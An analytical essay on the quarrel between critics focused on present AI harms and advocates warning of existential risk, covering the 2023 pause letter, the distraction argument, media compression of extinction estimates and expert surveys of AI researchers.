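On 27 November, Hollis Robbins (2026) suggested in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* that Alexander and Pinker have less to argue about than they think. Writing as a parody of Rand, she said they both believe that AI is dangerous, that governments should regulate it and that nobody should ban it. She wrote that they disagree only about the nature of the machine.

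Pinker and Alexander both think AI is dangerous, but they mean different things. In 2022 Pinker listed mass unemployment, unfair sorting of people and deliberate deception, and compared these hazards to falls, fires and drownings, each of which needs its own combination of "policies and patches". Alexander means a substantial chance that everyone dies. Someone could accept everything on Pinker's list and still put the risk of extinction at zero.

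The agreement on regulation is similar. By Robbins's own account, Pinker proposes safeguards that include liability for harm, while Alexander wants limits on computing power. Liability suits the hazards on Pinker's 2022 list, but limits on computing power make sense if the main danger is a system that nobody can control. She also reports that Alexander sees only two acceptable futures, one where alignment research succeeds and one where minds smarter than ours are permanently banned. That contradicts her statement that neither man wants a ban, unless she meant a ban on the AI that exists today.

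Part of the dispute is also about people more than machines. Robbins reports that Pinker takes comfort from AI's dependence on chips and electricity that humans supply, while Alexander expects humans to hand over that control themselves. She also says that Pinker calls concern for the suffering of machines "depraved". That word is much harder than "preposterous" to apply to an idea without also applying it to the person who holds it.

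## The quarrel over present harms and future risks

Researchers who otherwise have little in common with Pinker have long studied some of the hazards on his 2022 list, such as the unfair sorting of people. They study the harm that AI systems already do, often to people with little power to object, and many of them think talk of extinction competes with this harm for attention. Their quarrel with risk advocates began before 2023, but a footnote made it public in March of that year.

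### The footnote

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023, called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published the letter, and more than 27,000 people had signed it by early May. Its argument begins with the claim that "extensive research" has shown that "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks". A footnote cites 12 works in support, in alphabetical order, starting with a paper by four critics of the AI industry.

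In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked whether language models can be too big. They used "stochastic parrot" to mean a model that strings likely words together without understanding them. The paper supports the claim that AI poses serious risks, but the risks it describes don't depend on machines rivalling human intelligence.

The four authors answered on 31 March with a *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* on the website of DAIR, Gebru's research institute. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed those recommendations. Fox Business quotes much of the statement in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

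| | The 2021 paper | The pause letter | The authors' statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | Ever larger language models | Systems with "human-competitive intelligence" | Companies' exploitative practices; the "powerful digital minds" are imaginary |
| Training data | Select and document it, don't take in everything on the web | No mention | Companies take it without permission and should have to disclose it |
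| Synthetic media | Proposed ways to identify it, by the authors' own account | Proposes watermarks and records of provenance | Agrees with that proposal |
| What to do about large models | Weigh environmental and financial costs first; look for other research directions | Pause training above GPT-4; audits and liability | Make builders responsible for what their systems produce |

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, defended the footnote in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. "If we cite someone, it just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence," he said. That is a fair standard, but the footnote fails it, because the paper's authors reject the sentence's description of AI. The institute could have argued, as its own inference from the paper, that if today's language models do harm, more capable ones will do more. Instead, the footnote presents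 that inference as the paper's finding. Like the quotations Torres complained about, the footnote misrepresents a supposed ally rather than an opponent, so it isn't a straw man.

Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut, also objected to how the letter used her work. She had co-written a paper arguing that present-day AI could worsen existential threats by influencing decisions about climate change and nuclear war. She told Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to do that. She was therefore worried about both existential risk and present-day systems. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, whose work the footnote also cites, stood by the letter.

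### What each side said about the other

The most serious charge in the statement was that the letter addressed none of the harm AI was already doing. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) named three kinds of harm: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. The letter did not address the first. On the second, the institute asked whether to let machines "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth" and proposed watermarks, which Gebru and her colleagues praised. On the third, the institute wrote that unelected technology leaders must not make such decisions, a line they quoted with approval, but the letter did not mention inequality.

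To that extent the charge is plainly a straw man. A narrower charge would have been sound, because the letter's main demand, a pause on models more powerful than GPT-4, would not help an artist or a content moderator whom existing models had already harmed.

*Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter* also quotes their claim that the hypothetical risks are the focus of "a dangerous ideology called longtermism that ignores the ...". Longtermism is, loosely, the view that people in the far future matter as much as people alive now. That doesn't imply that living people matter less, and someone who expects AI to kill everyone within a decade can object to the prospect without any theory about the far future. The letter's signatories weren't all longtermists either, since they included Marcus and the economist Daron Acemoglu.

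The institute published *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) on the same day as the authors' statement. Asked there whether it was unconcerned about present harms, it answered "Absolutely not", listed discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers and the environment, and said it had supported the European Union's AI Act. This answer couldn't change the letter's content, but it is evidence of what the institute believed, and some of the institute's later work is consistent with it. In March 2026 Florida's governor directed state agencies to work with the institute on protecting families from dangerous AI companions. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four authors, told Reuters that ignoring active harms is "a privilege that some of us don't have". She had a point about the letter's priorities, but the institute was not ignoring those harms.

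People who warn about future risks from AI made the opposite complaint, that those who talk about present harms dismiss these risks. In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price, who had signed the pause letter, criticized the editors. Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He suggests commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that could end the species.

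Price quotes the editors accurately. They had called warnings about existential risk "fearmongering narratives" and contrasted them with "actual risks", so he can fairly say that they dismissed the danger. But his principle shows only that the danger deserves serious attention, not how much it should get when other problems need attention too. The editors had also claimed that the image of an all-powerful AI encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. Price treats this as an attack on scientists' motives, but doesn't answer it as a claim about effects, which it also is.

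The complaint that critics deny future danger is accurate for some of them. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, still holds that the term "artificial intelligence" refers to no coherent set of technologies, existing or near-future, so saying that she rejects warnings about superintelligent machines hardly distorts her view. Dori-Hacohen, however, is a critic who does not deny future danger, so a risk advocate's answer to Bender does not address Dori-Hacohen's position.

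### Two camps or many

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, describe the stereotypes these complaints rely on. In these stereotypes, the "Ethics" camp cares about bias, inequality and the treatment of workers, thinks the problems are social, and rejects the excitement about AI as hype. The "Alignment" camp cares about extinction, thinks the problems are technical, and takes its philosophy from effective altruism. Bristow and colleagues capitalize both names to mark them as caricatures.

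Bristow and colleagues also collect insults from the dispute. Some in Ethics have explained the fear of extinction by saying that elites are unlikely to suffer from AI "unless everyone else on the planet does first". People in Alignment have reportedly dismissed bias as a "pet issue" and compared work on it to rearranging the deck chairs on the *Titanic*. Bristow and colleagues withhold some of their references to protect individuals, so nobody else can check whether the speaker was typical, or whether the "pet issue" remark meant something milder in context.

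They think some of the differences are real. The main one is that the Alignment camp thinks it will eventually be possible to build AI that escapes human control, while the Ethics camp considers this negligibly likely in the foreseeable future, or impossible. The two camps also differ in their values, with Alignment mostly wanting to protect the greatest number of people, including future ones, and Ethics giving priority to those who are already worst off.

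If there is a 1% chance that AI will kill all 8 billion people, the expected toll is 80 million deaths. Someone who ranks problems by expected deaths will put this risk ahead of biased hiring software. Someone who gives priority to the worst off might not, because the people the software rejects are owed help now. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected toll is eight deaths, and both will probably start with the software. So the two sides could agree on a 1% risk and still argue about priorities, but most of the quarrel would disappear if they both came to think the risk was tiny.

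Much of the rest of the quarrel comes from the labels. Calling bias "near-term" and loss of control "long-term" is misleading if bias will persist for decades and loss of control could do serious harm within ten years. Reserving "safety" for extinction implies that a wrongful arrest caused by faulty software isn't a safety matter for the person arrested. Bristow and colleagues also find that both groups distrust technology companies, worry about competitive pressure and support many of the same regulations. Neither label covers open-source developers, security specialists, or people who want AI to advance as fast as possible. But the paper is an informed essay, not a survey, so it can't show how many people hold each combination of views.

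### The distraction argument, premise by premise

People have claimed both before and after the letter that warnings about extinction distract from present harms. Before it, specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* worried that stories about superintelligence, though important, might draw attention away from pressing current issues. According to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), Bender told the BBC in May 2026 that companies were "saying 'look over here'" to hide environmental damage and the exploitation of workers.

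Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set the argument out formally. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives come to dominate the policy debate, while asking to regulate themselves.
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
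- Political leaders write laws about future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject at least one of them.

Swoboda and colleagues grant that funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. They think the success of ChatGPT explains this growth better than fear of extinction does, and that it also explains much of the fear. They accept that executives are prominent in AI policy debates, but point out that tobacco and energy executives were prominent too, and usually played down the dangers of their products.

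Their evidence about companies' public statements is weaker, because the two episodes they mention can't show what companies usually talk about. Google's chief executive called biased output from an image generator "unacceptable" in 2024, but the company was responding to a scandal it couldn't ignore. OpenAI whistleblowers accused the company of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks. This episode is more relevant, since a company that wanted the public to dwell on catastrophe would have little reason to silence people who warned of it.

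They cite legislation in California, where in 2024 the governor signed several bills about deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order also dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs.

They reject the second premise because attention need not be zero-sum, and worry about one danger of a technology can make people more alert to its others. They concede that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing bias and toxic language from a dataset is a sensible response to present harms, but might do nothing about a system that escapes control.

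Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute and so has a stake in the answer. A larger problem is that the reconstructed argument relies on more than some critics have claimed. Swoboda and colleagues say they did not aim for exact fidelity to particular critics. A simpler argument is that regulators have limited time, that extinction now takes up some of it, and that they would otherwise have spent part of that time on present harms. *Scientific American* published something close to this in August 2023, when Alex Hanna and Bender wrote that corporate laboratories "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Refuting the claims about investment and executives does not refute this simpler argument. The objections about legislation and zero-sum attention do apply to it, but they depend on facts that have to be measured.

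Some critics add that companies cause the distraction on purpose. That is a form of the corporate-plot claim, and it needs evidence about intentions as well as effects.

### Policy, searches, followers and grants

Swoboda and colleagues take much of their evidence from a late 2023 forum post whose author looked for signs of distraction in the months after the pause letter. The author worked in AI governance and felt closer to the risk advocates, but also reported results that didn't favor that side.

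American policymakers showed little sign of being distracted from present harms. In addition to the executive order, there were bipartisan bills in Congress on privacy, workers' rights, deepfakes and other such issues. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, however, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. The organisers had said they thought other forums were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation.

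The post also used Google searches to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in other topics. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, rose by 0.3, and searches about copyright fell by 0.3. Searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1, a small but statistically significant drop. For most topics the effect was indistinguishable from zero. The author admitted that the model probably left out other causes that affect both kinds of search. On Twitter, several well-known critics, including Bender, gained followers faster once extinction was in the news, perhaps partly because journalists wanted someone to argue the other side.

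Grants to organisations working on present harms grew. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three, almost four times as much per year. Its funding for DAIR rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. These figures make a sudden collapse in funding very unlikely. They can't show whether the grants would have grown even more without the talk of extinction, and foundations often take months to change course.

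### What the headlines did to public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested one version of the argument by experiment in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online studies between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

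Participants then rated whether AI could cause each of several existential risks, immediate harms and benefits, how likely each was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. If warnings about extinction distract people from immediate harms, participants who read them should rate those harms lower than the control group does. The table gives the effect of the existential headlines in scale points. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses.

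| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe, at least on the five-point scale. Only one result suggests distraction, the drop of 0.42 in Study 2, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction (P = 0.051). The larger Study 3 did not reproduce it. Calculated from Study 3's P value of 0.45, the 95% interval for that effect is about −0.2 to +0.4, which is compatible with a slight drop but not with one of 0.42.

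However, Study 3 included no Britons, and its participants rated every statement in each category, whereas those in Study 2 rated one. The drop may therefore have been real among British readers, though there is no particular reason to think so. The article's discussion of the results, which reports no "consistent evidence" of distraction, is more exact than its title.

In every group in Study 3, people thought that immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing them. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and likewise found that concern rises when messages deal with lost jobs, relationships and mental health. They work for advocacy and campaign organisations that want to mobilise the public, and they think extinction campaigns have failed to do so. If they are right, warnings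 about extinction are a poor way to distract the public from its other worries, and risk advocates have a practical reason to talk about present harms.

The experiments have more important limits than the missing British participants. Reading five headlines once is not like years of news coverage. Participants also rated each danger separately, so they could rate them all highly, whereas a legislator with time for only one hearing or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi measured public concern, and their results do not show how talk of extinction affects laws or grants.

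*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post sympathetic to the risk advocates, reports that Hoes checked the claim about distraction "and the claim simply is not true". As far as the data go, that is correct for the claim she tested, but it does not answer Hanna and Bender, who were writing about regulators. As a reply to them, it would be a straw man. The post fairly points out that Hoes was unlikely to be biased in favor of people who warn of existential risk, since she called it "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results. She was more careful in the University of Zurich's press release, where she said that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

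Testing the claim about regulators and funders would take different data. Researchers could compare how legislative committees divided their hearings between present harms and future risks before and after March 2023. They could also use the records of foundations that fund both kinds of work to check whether applications about bias or working conditions were less successful in years when those foundations gave more to research on extinction.

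## Media coverage compared with what researchers say in surveys

Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments read headlines, which are also where many people learn what AI researchers think. A headline has room for about a dozen words, but a careful claim about existential risk usually needs more to state its conditions, the period it covers, and whether it concerns extinction or some other disaster. Media compression is the loss of such details when someone cuts an argument to a headline, a label or a short quotation. A critic who has seen only the short version can attack a straw man in good faith.

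### How a warning gets shorter

In September 2026, in the days after Coxon left Anthropic, several other researchers said how worried they were. The notes to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collect three of their estimates. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes a fourth, from Christiano.

| Researcher | Estimate | Outcome | Period | Condition |
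|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% | Extinction | Next ten years | None stated |
| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | Extinction | None stated | None stated |
| Marcus Williams | 70% | Extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| Paul Christiano | "Meaningful risk" | Irreversible loss of control | "Very near term" | None stated |

Hubinger put the risk at 10% or more over ten years, and Williams, who works at OpenAI, put it at 70% over three. If the risk is the same every year, Hubinger's minimum is about 1% a year (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90) and Williams's estimate is about 33% a year (0.67³ ≈ 0.30). That gap is roughly thirtyfold, while a reader who saw only 10% and 70% would think it was sevenfold. However, Williams was describing a world in which nobody regulates AI or slows it down, and Hubinger had set no such condition.

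A report that omits Williams's condition, that AI is not effectively regulated, is left with "a 70% chance of extinction". A reader who accepts his estimate, thinks effective regulation is as likely as not, and expects it to cut the risk to 10% would put the overall risk at 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10%, or 40%. The condition also gives governments a reason to regulate.

Coverage then replaces the number with a shorter label, "doomer", which people apply to someone who says 10% as readily as to someone who says 70%. A reporter looking for a quotation also has a strong incentive to choose the most vivid one. In September that was Coxon's charge that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", which Tom's Hardware put in the headline of *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. A skeptic who replies that engineers are not gamblers is responding to Coxon's phrase without addressing Williams's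 argument.

Headlines can keep more of the detail. The Tom's Hardware headline also includes Hubinger's figure, the ten-year period and the fact that one researcher was speaking, although a chance that AI "could" kill everyone is strictly different from a chance that it will. Chivers's headline is less precise because it uses the phrase "human extinction warning", while Christiano spoke of permanently losing control, which people might survive. Both outcomes are existential risks, but the arguments against them differ. A critic could answer the headline well by pointing out how hard it would be for a machine to find and kill every last person, but that wouldn't answer Christiano's concern.

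People quoted in the media also simplify. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post in which Coxon wrote that "the people building AI earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. This attributes the belief to everyone who builds AI, including LeCun, who does not hold it. Russell's claim in *Vanity Fair* that a coffee-fetching robot would kill anyone in its way was also stronger than his own mathematics supports. Coxon added that executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press to sound sensible. If he is right, some coverage makes them seem less worried than they are.

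In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, the technology journalist Bode (2026) responded to a wave of such stories by writing that the press had spent weeks telling the public that software "had gained human-level awareness" and was about to kill everybody. The headlines in Semafor, Zeteo and Tom's Hardware contain no claim about awareness, and none of the four estimates depends on it. As a description of those reports, Bode's sentence is a straw man. He may be right about some other outlet, if one published the story he describes, but the claim still isn't Hubinger's or Christiano's. Bode also sees danger in AI, and says that people's hurried adoption of half-finished AI could have many fatal results.

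### One member speaks for the group

Spokesperson framing can mislead an audience even if every quotation is complete. Suppose five researchers put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 95%. The median estimate is 10%, but the researcher who says 95% is the best known, so she is the one interviewed on television, and viewers conclude that researchers expect disaster. A skeptic then argues, perhaps correctly, that humanity has at least a one in five chance of avoiding catastrophe. Four of the five researchers already agreed with that, so the skeptic has argued against a weak man, a view that only one of them holds.

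Her estimate also distorts the mean, raising it from 9.25% to 26.4%, which is higher than the other four estimates. It raises the median only from 7.5% to 10%. If the famous member were the one who says 2%, viewers would make the opposite mistake and think the group was relaxed.

*Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide to the dispute by the news agency AFP, published by the South African broadcaster eNCA, lists five people under the heading "The doomers": Amodei, Hinton, Bengio, Tegmark and Yudkowsky. Amodei runs a company that builds some of the most capable AI in the world. Yudkowsky is almost certain that such AI will kill everyone. Alexander quotes Hinton as putting the chance that AI would destroy humanity at between 10% and 50%. The guide gives no probabilities, so a reader can't tell that an argument against Yudkowsky's near-certainty would not refute Hinton's view.

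The opposing camp consists of accelerationists who "make their fortunes" on technology's success, such as Andreessen and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia. LeCun is last on that list, as someone who has long called the warnings overblown. The cautious middle contains only large companies. Marcus, Bender, and Narayanan and Kapoor are missing, so a reader could easily conclude that people who doubt AI will cause extinction also oppose regulation. Newton's two camps left out much the same people.

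The guide is not a straw man, because it refutes nobody and attributes to no one an argument they would reject. A who's who of a few hundred words has to sort people somehow. But a critic who mistook its headings for people's positions could use them as weak men. The *Irish Times* column *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* (Linehan, 2026) includes the complaint that coverage leaves readers "uncomfortably short on answers". Its title is a question about people, which is natural when the news names people but gives little of their reasoning.

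### What content analyses have counted

Researchers use content analysis to find out what coverage is usually like, which two articles and a handful of headlines can't show. They sort a large sample of articles into fixed categories and count them. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) says there is still relatively little large-scale research on how people discuss AI. One early example it cites is Fast and Horvitz's analysis of 30 years of *New York Times* articles, which found growing concern about losing control of AI alongside hope for benefits in fields such as healthcare.

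Older studies often didn't track existential risk. *The news framing of artificial intelligence* covers 3,098 articles from the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo* over about a decade. It tracks surveillance, biased data, cyber-attacks and disinformation as risks, but not extinction, so it can't show how much coverage extinction received.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares 5,846 articles from 18 news sites, published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The researchers used software to classify what each sentence described, and found that the share of sentences about AI that described danger rose significantly after the launch. People who read those sentences found that AI was more often the source of the danger and less often the solution to some other problem. The share of AI mentions that appeared in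 sentences containing quotations and comments also rose. Coverage that quotes more people depends more on whom reporters contact, but this count doesn't identify the people quoted.

AI news increased so sharply that almost every AI topic got more coverage. If a topic's share falls from 10% to 5% while total coverage triples, it still gets 50% more articles. This may help explain why each side thinks the other gets all the attention.

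*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares coverage of AI risks in six countries, using categories from a risk catalogue compiled at MIT. Socioeconomic and environmental harms received the most coverage. The choice of outlets may have contributed to this result, since almost a quarter of the 7,983 articles from American sites came from *Forbes*, *Fortune* and *Business Insider*, which have more reason than most outlets to cover jobs and markets. Even so, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that coverage of extinction has displaced coverage of all other AI risks.

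The media publish plenty about extinction too. In June 2023 a blogger at the University of Nottingham searched a press database for articles mentioning both AI and "existential risk" and found over 2,000. The search would also have picked up articles that used the phrase once to mock it. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* examined reporting in the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023 and found it more nuanced and critical than people had assumed.

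None of these studies compared articles with the statements they reported to count the missing conditions, and no study appears to have traced a rebuttal back to a compressed report. The claim that compression produces straw men is therefore plausible but untested. To test it, researchers could collect a few hundred rebuttals, record whether each critic cites the original statement or a news story about it, and compare how often the two groups misstate the claim. People who look up originals are probably more careful anyway, so researchers would have to adjust for that. Compression also can't explain every straw man. Russell and LeCun misdescribed each other in a thread that contained the original words, and Newton published the wrong version of Marcus's view after Marcus had emailed him the actual one.

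### A poll turned against Bostrom

Surveys should correct the impression that a few famous researchers speak for the whole field, because they give researchers who rarely speak publicly the same weight. But people can oversimplify a survey as easily as an argument, and they were already doing so ten years ago.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) asked experts when machines would reach a high level of intelligence. The median respondent gave a 50% chance by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Respondents put the chance that this would be "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at about one in three. Bostrom had already used these results in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

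Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, distrusted Bostrom's survey results. He fairly objected that many respondents had attended conferences on the theory of AI or on artificial general intelligence, and so were likely to take superintelligence seriously. Etzioni polled the 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, all eminent researchers, and 80 answered. He gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when it would arrive. Nobody chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. In a September 2016 *MIT Technology Review* article titled *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity*, Etzioni added the last two groups together and wrote that 92.5% of respondents thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon.

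Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell pointed out in the same magazine in November that Etzioni had not asked the fellows about a threat. They argued that Bostrom's case rested on how hard it would be to control a superintelligence, whenever it came. "More than 25 years" from 2016 means any time after 2041, which is compatible with the median date in Bostrom's own poll. But Müller and Bostrom had asked about a lower level of intelligence than Etzioni did, so the two sets of dates are not strictly comparable.

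Etzioni's poll was relevant evidence against Bostrom's dates, especially the quarter of respondents who said never. Using it against Bostrom's argument about control was a plain straw man, because that treated a claim about what would follow from superintelligence as a claim that superintelligence was close. The title of Dafoe and Russell's reply, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, also overstated the case, since two worried authors are not evidence about the profession. Finding out whether researchers were worried required surveying them.

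### What AI Impacts asked

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, most recently in 2024. For the 2023 survey, it wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI research venues. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses, a response rate of 15%.

Each respondent got one of three questions about catastrophe, chosen at random. The general question was how likely it is that progress in AI will lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The second was how likely that outcome is within the next 100 years, and the third was how likely it is as a result of humans being unable to control advanced AI. The median answers were 5%, 5% and 10%.

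Those answers are inconsistent. A catastrophe caused by loss of control is one of the catastrophes that AI could cause, so it can't be more probable than all of them combined. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the result suggests that naming a mechanism makes a catastrophe easier to imagine. It also means a median of 5% isn't a precise measurement.

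The spread of answers matters more than the median. For the general question, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 answers, three times the median, because some people gave very high estimates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the results, reports that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the wording, saw a "greater than 10% chance" of catastrophe. "Greater than" must be a slip for "at least", because no version had a median above 10%, and more than half of a group cannot be above its median. The difference matters when people answer in round numbers, because only "at least" includes everyone who wrote exactly 10%.

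News sites simplified these results further. The science site IFLScience mistakenly reported 5% as the mean, which makes the researchers sound calmer and more united than they were. BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers* said that, according to researchers, "there is a 5 percent chance" that superhuman AI will cause human extinction. That wording leaves out disempowerment and presents 5% as a shared estimate, although many respondents gave less than 5% and more than two fifths gave at least 10%.

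In September 2026 AI Impacts published the 2024 results, which Alexander cited against the claim of a corporate plot. He also reports that 72% of the 1,580 respondents wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. Over half of them put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, so the median was at least 10%. The median was already 10% in 2023 when the question was about loss of control, so the apparent doubling from a year earlier means that researchers became more worried only if the new figure comes from one of the other wordings. Alexander doesn't specify which wording produced it. He guesses that the numbers would be higher still today, which may well be true.

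### Objections to the headline figures

In spring 2023, campaigners told audiences that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extinction from AI. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute and a prominent skeptic, checked the claim against the 2022 survey it came from. She pointed out that most of the invited researchers had not replied, and that only some of the 738 who did had answered the relevant question.

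AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by the survey's leader, Katja Grace, answers the second point. The computer chose at random who saw which question, so a smaller group makes the result less exact but doesn't bias it. With 160 answers, for example, the margin of error on "half" would be about eight percentage points. Mitchell's first point is harder to answer, because a result of "half of those who answered" means "half of AI researchers" only if the people who answered resemble those who didn't.

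In the discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Christiano asked a critic to say how large the response bias might be, and suggested imagining that worried researchers were three times as likely to respond. If 40% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, dividing their number by three leaves 13.3 worried researchers for every 60 unworried ones, so the true share would be about 18%. That is less than half the published figure, but still nearly a fifth of the profession.

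Grace thinks a bias of that size is very unlikely. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". Of those who began the 2023 survey, 95% reached its final page, so few people quit over the questions about extinction. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Among people who had given the subject little or no thought, the median estimate was still 5%.

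That last result is good evidence that committed risk advocates didn't produce the headline figure. A skeptic could also argue that the number can hardly reflect expertise if people who have barely considered the question give the same median as everyone else. Grace concedes that the estimates are unreliable as forecasts. She thinks they matter because they refute many people's assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried. The data support her modest claim well.

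Self-selection can be severe when organisers don't guard against it. Attendees at a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered a version of the AI Impacts question before the event began. Most had presumably come because of the subject. Their mean estimate was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the researchers.

According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, other critics object that asking people for a probability of extinction promotes the idea that extinction is a serious possibility. Some evidence also suggests that the form of the question greatly affects the answers. Grace cites work by Karger and colleagues in which people first read examples of rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction were almost a million times lower than those given as percentages.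 Grace replies that someone who means one in a million would round to 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that nobody knows which form better reflects what people believe. The rounding argument is convincing for people who answered 10% or 50%, but the uncertainty about which form is better leaves skeptics with a reasonable doubt about the small answers.

Grace herself raises the most useful objection, which is that the question covers extinction and severe disempowerment together, so the answers can't show how much probability researchers put on everyone dying. Some respondents wrote in outcomes other than extinction, and she suspects that literal extinction accounts for only a small share of the probability. She warns that reporting the result as a "risk of extinction" can mislead. BroBible's sentence is wrong by that standard, as were the campaigners in 2023.

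### What worries researchers most

A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" The researchers answered in their own words instead of estimating probabilities. The team's article about the results is titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation). According to a blog post, Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), 3% named existential risk.

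An open question avoids prompting respondents to mention extinction, but the blog's title changes what the 3% figure means. A researcher who thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe, and is certain that AI is spreading misinformation now, may sincerely answer "misinformation". That researcher would be in the 97% in the UCL survey and in the worried half in the AI Impacts survey, so the two results are compatible. A skeptic who cites the 3% as proof that researchers dismiss existential risk attributes to them a view that the UCL team never asked about. A risk advocate makes the reverse mistake by citing the 5% median as proof that extinction is what researchers worry about.

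Grace has also criticised the UCL survey's methods. Its response rate was 4%, and the team apparently excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires. Both points are relevant even though she runs the rival survey. Tech Brew (2025) quotes the UCL team's complaint that the range of researchers' views is "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people". The complaint describes spokesperson framing, but it is the team's opinion about public debate, since a survey of researchers can't measure who gets heard.

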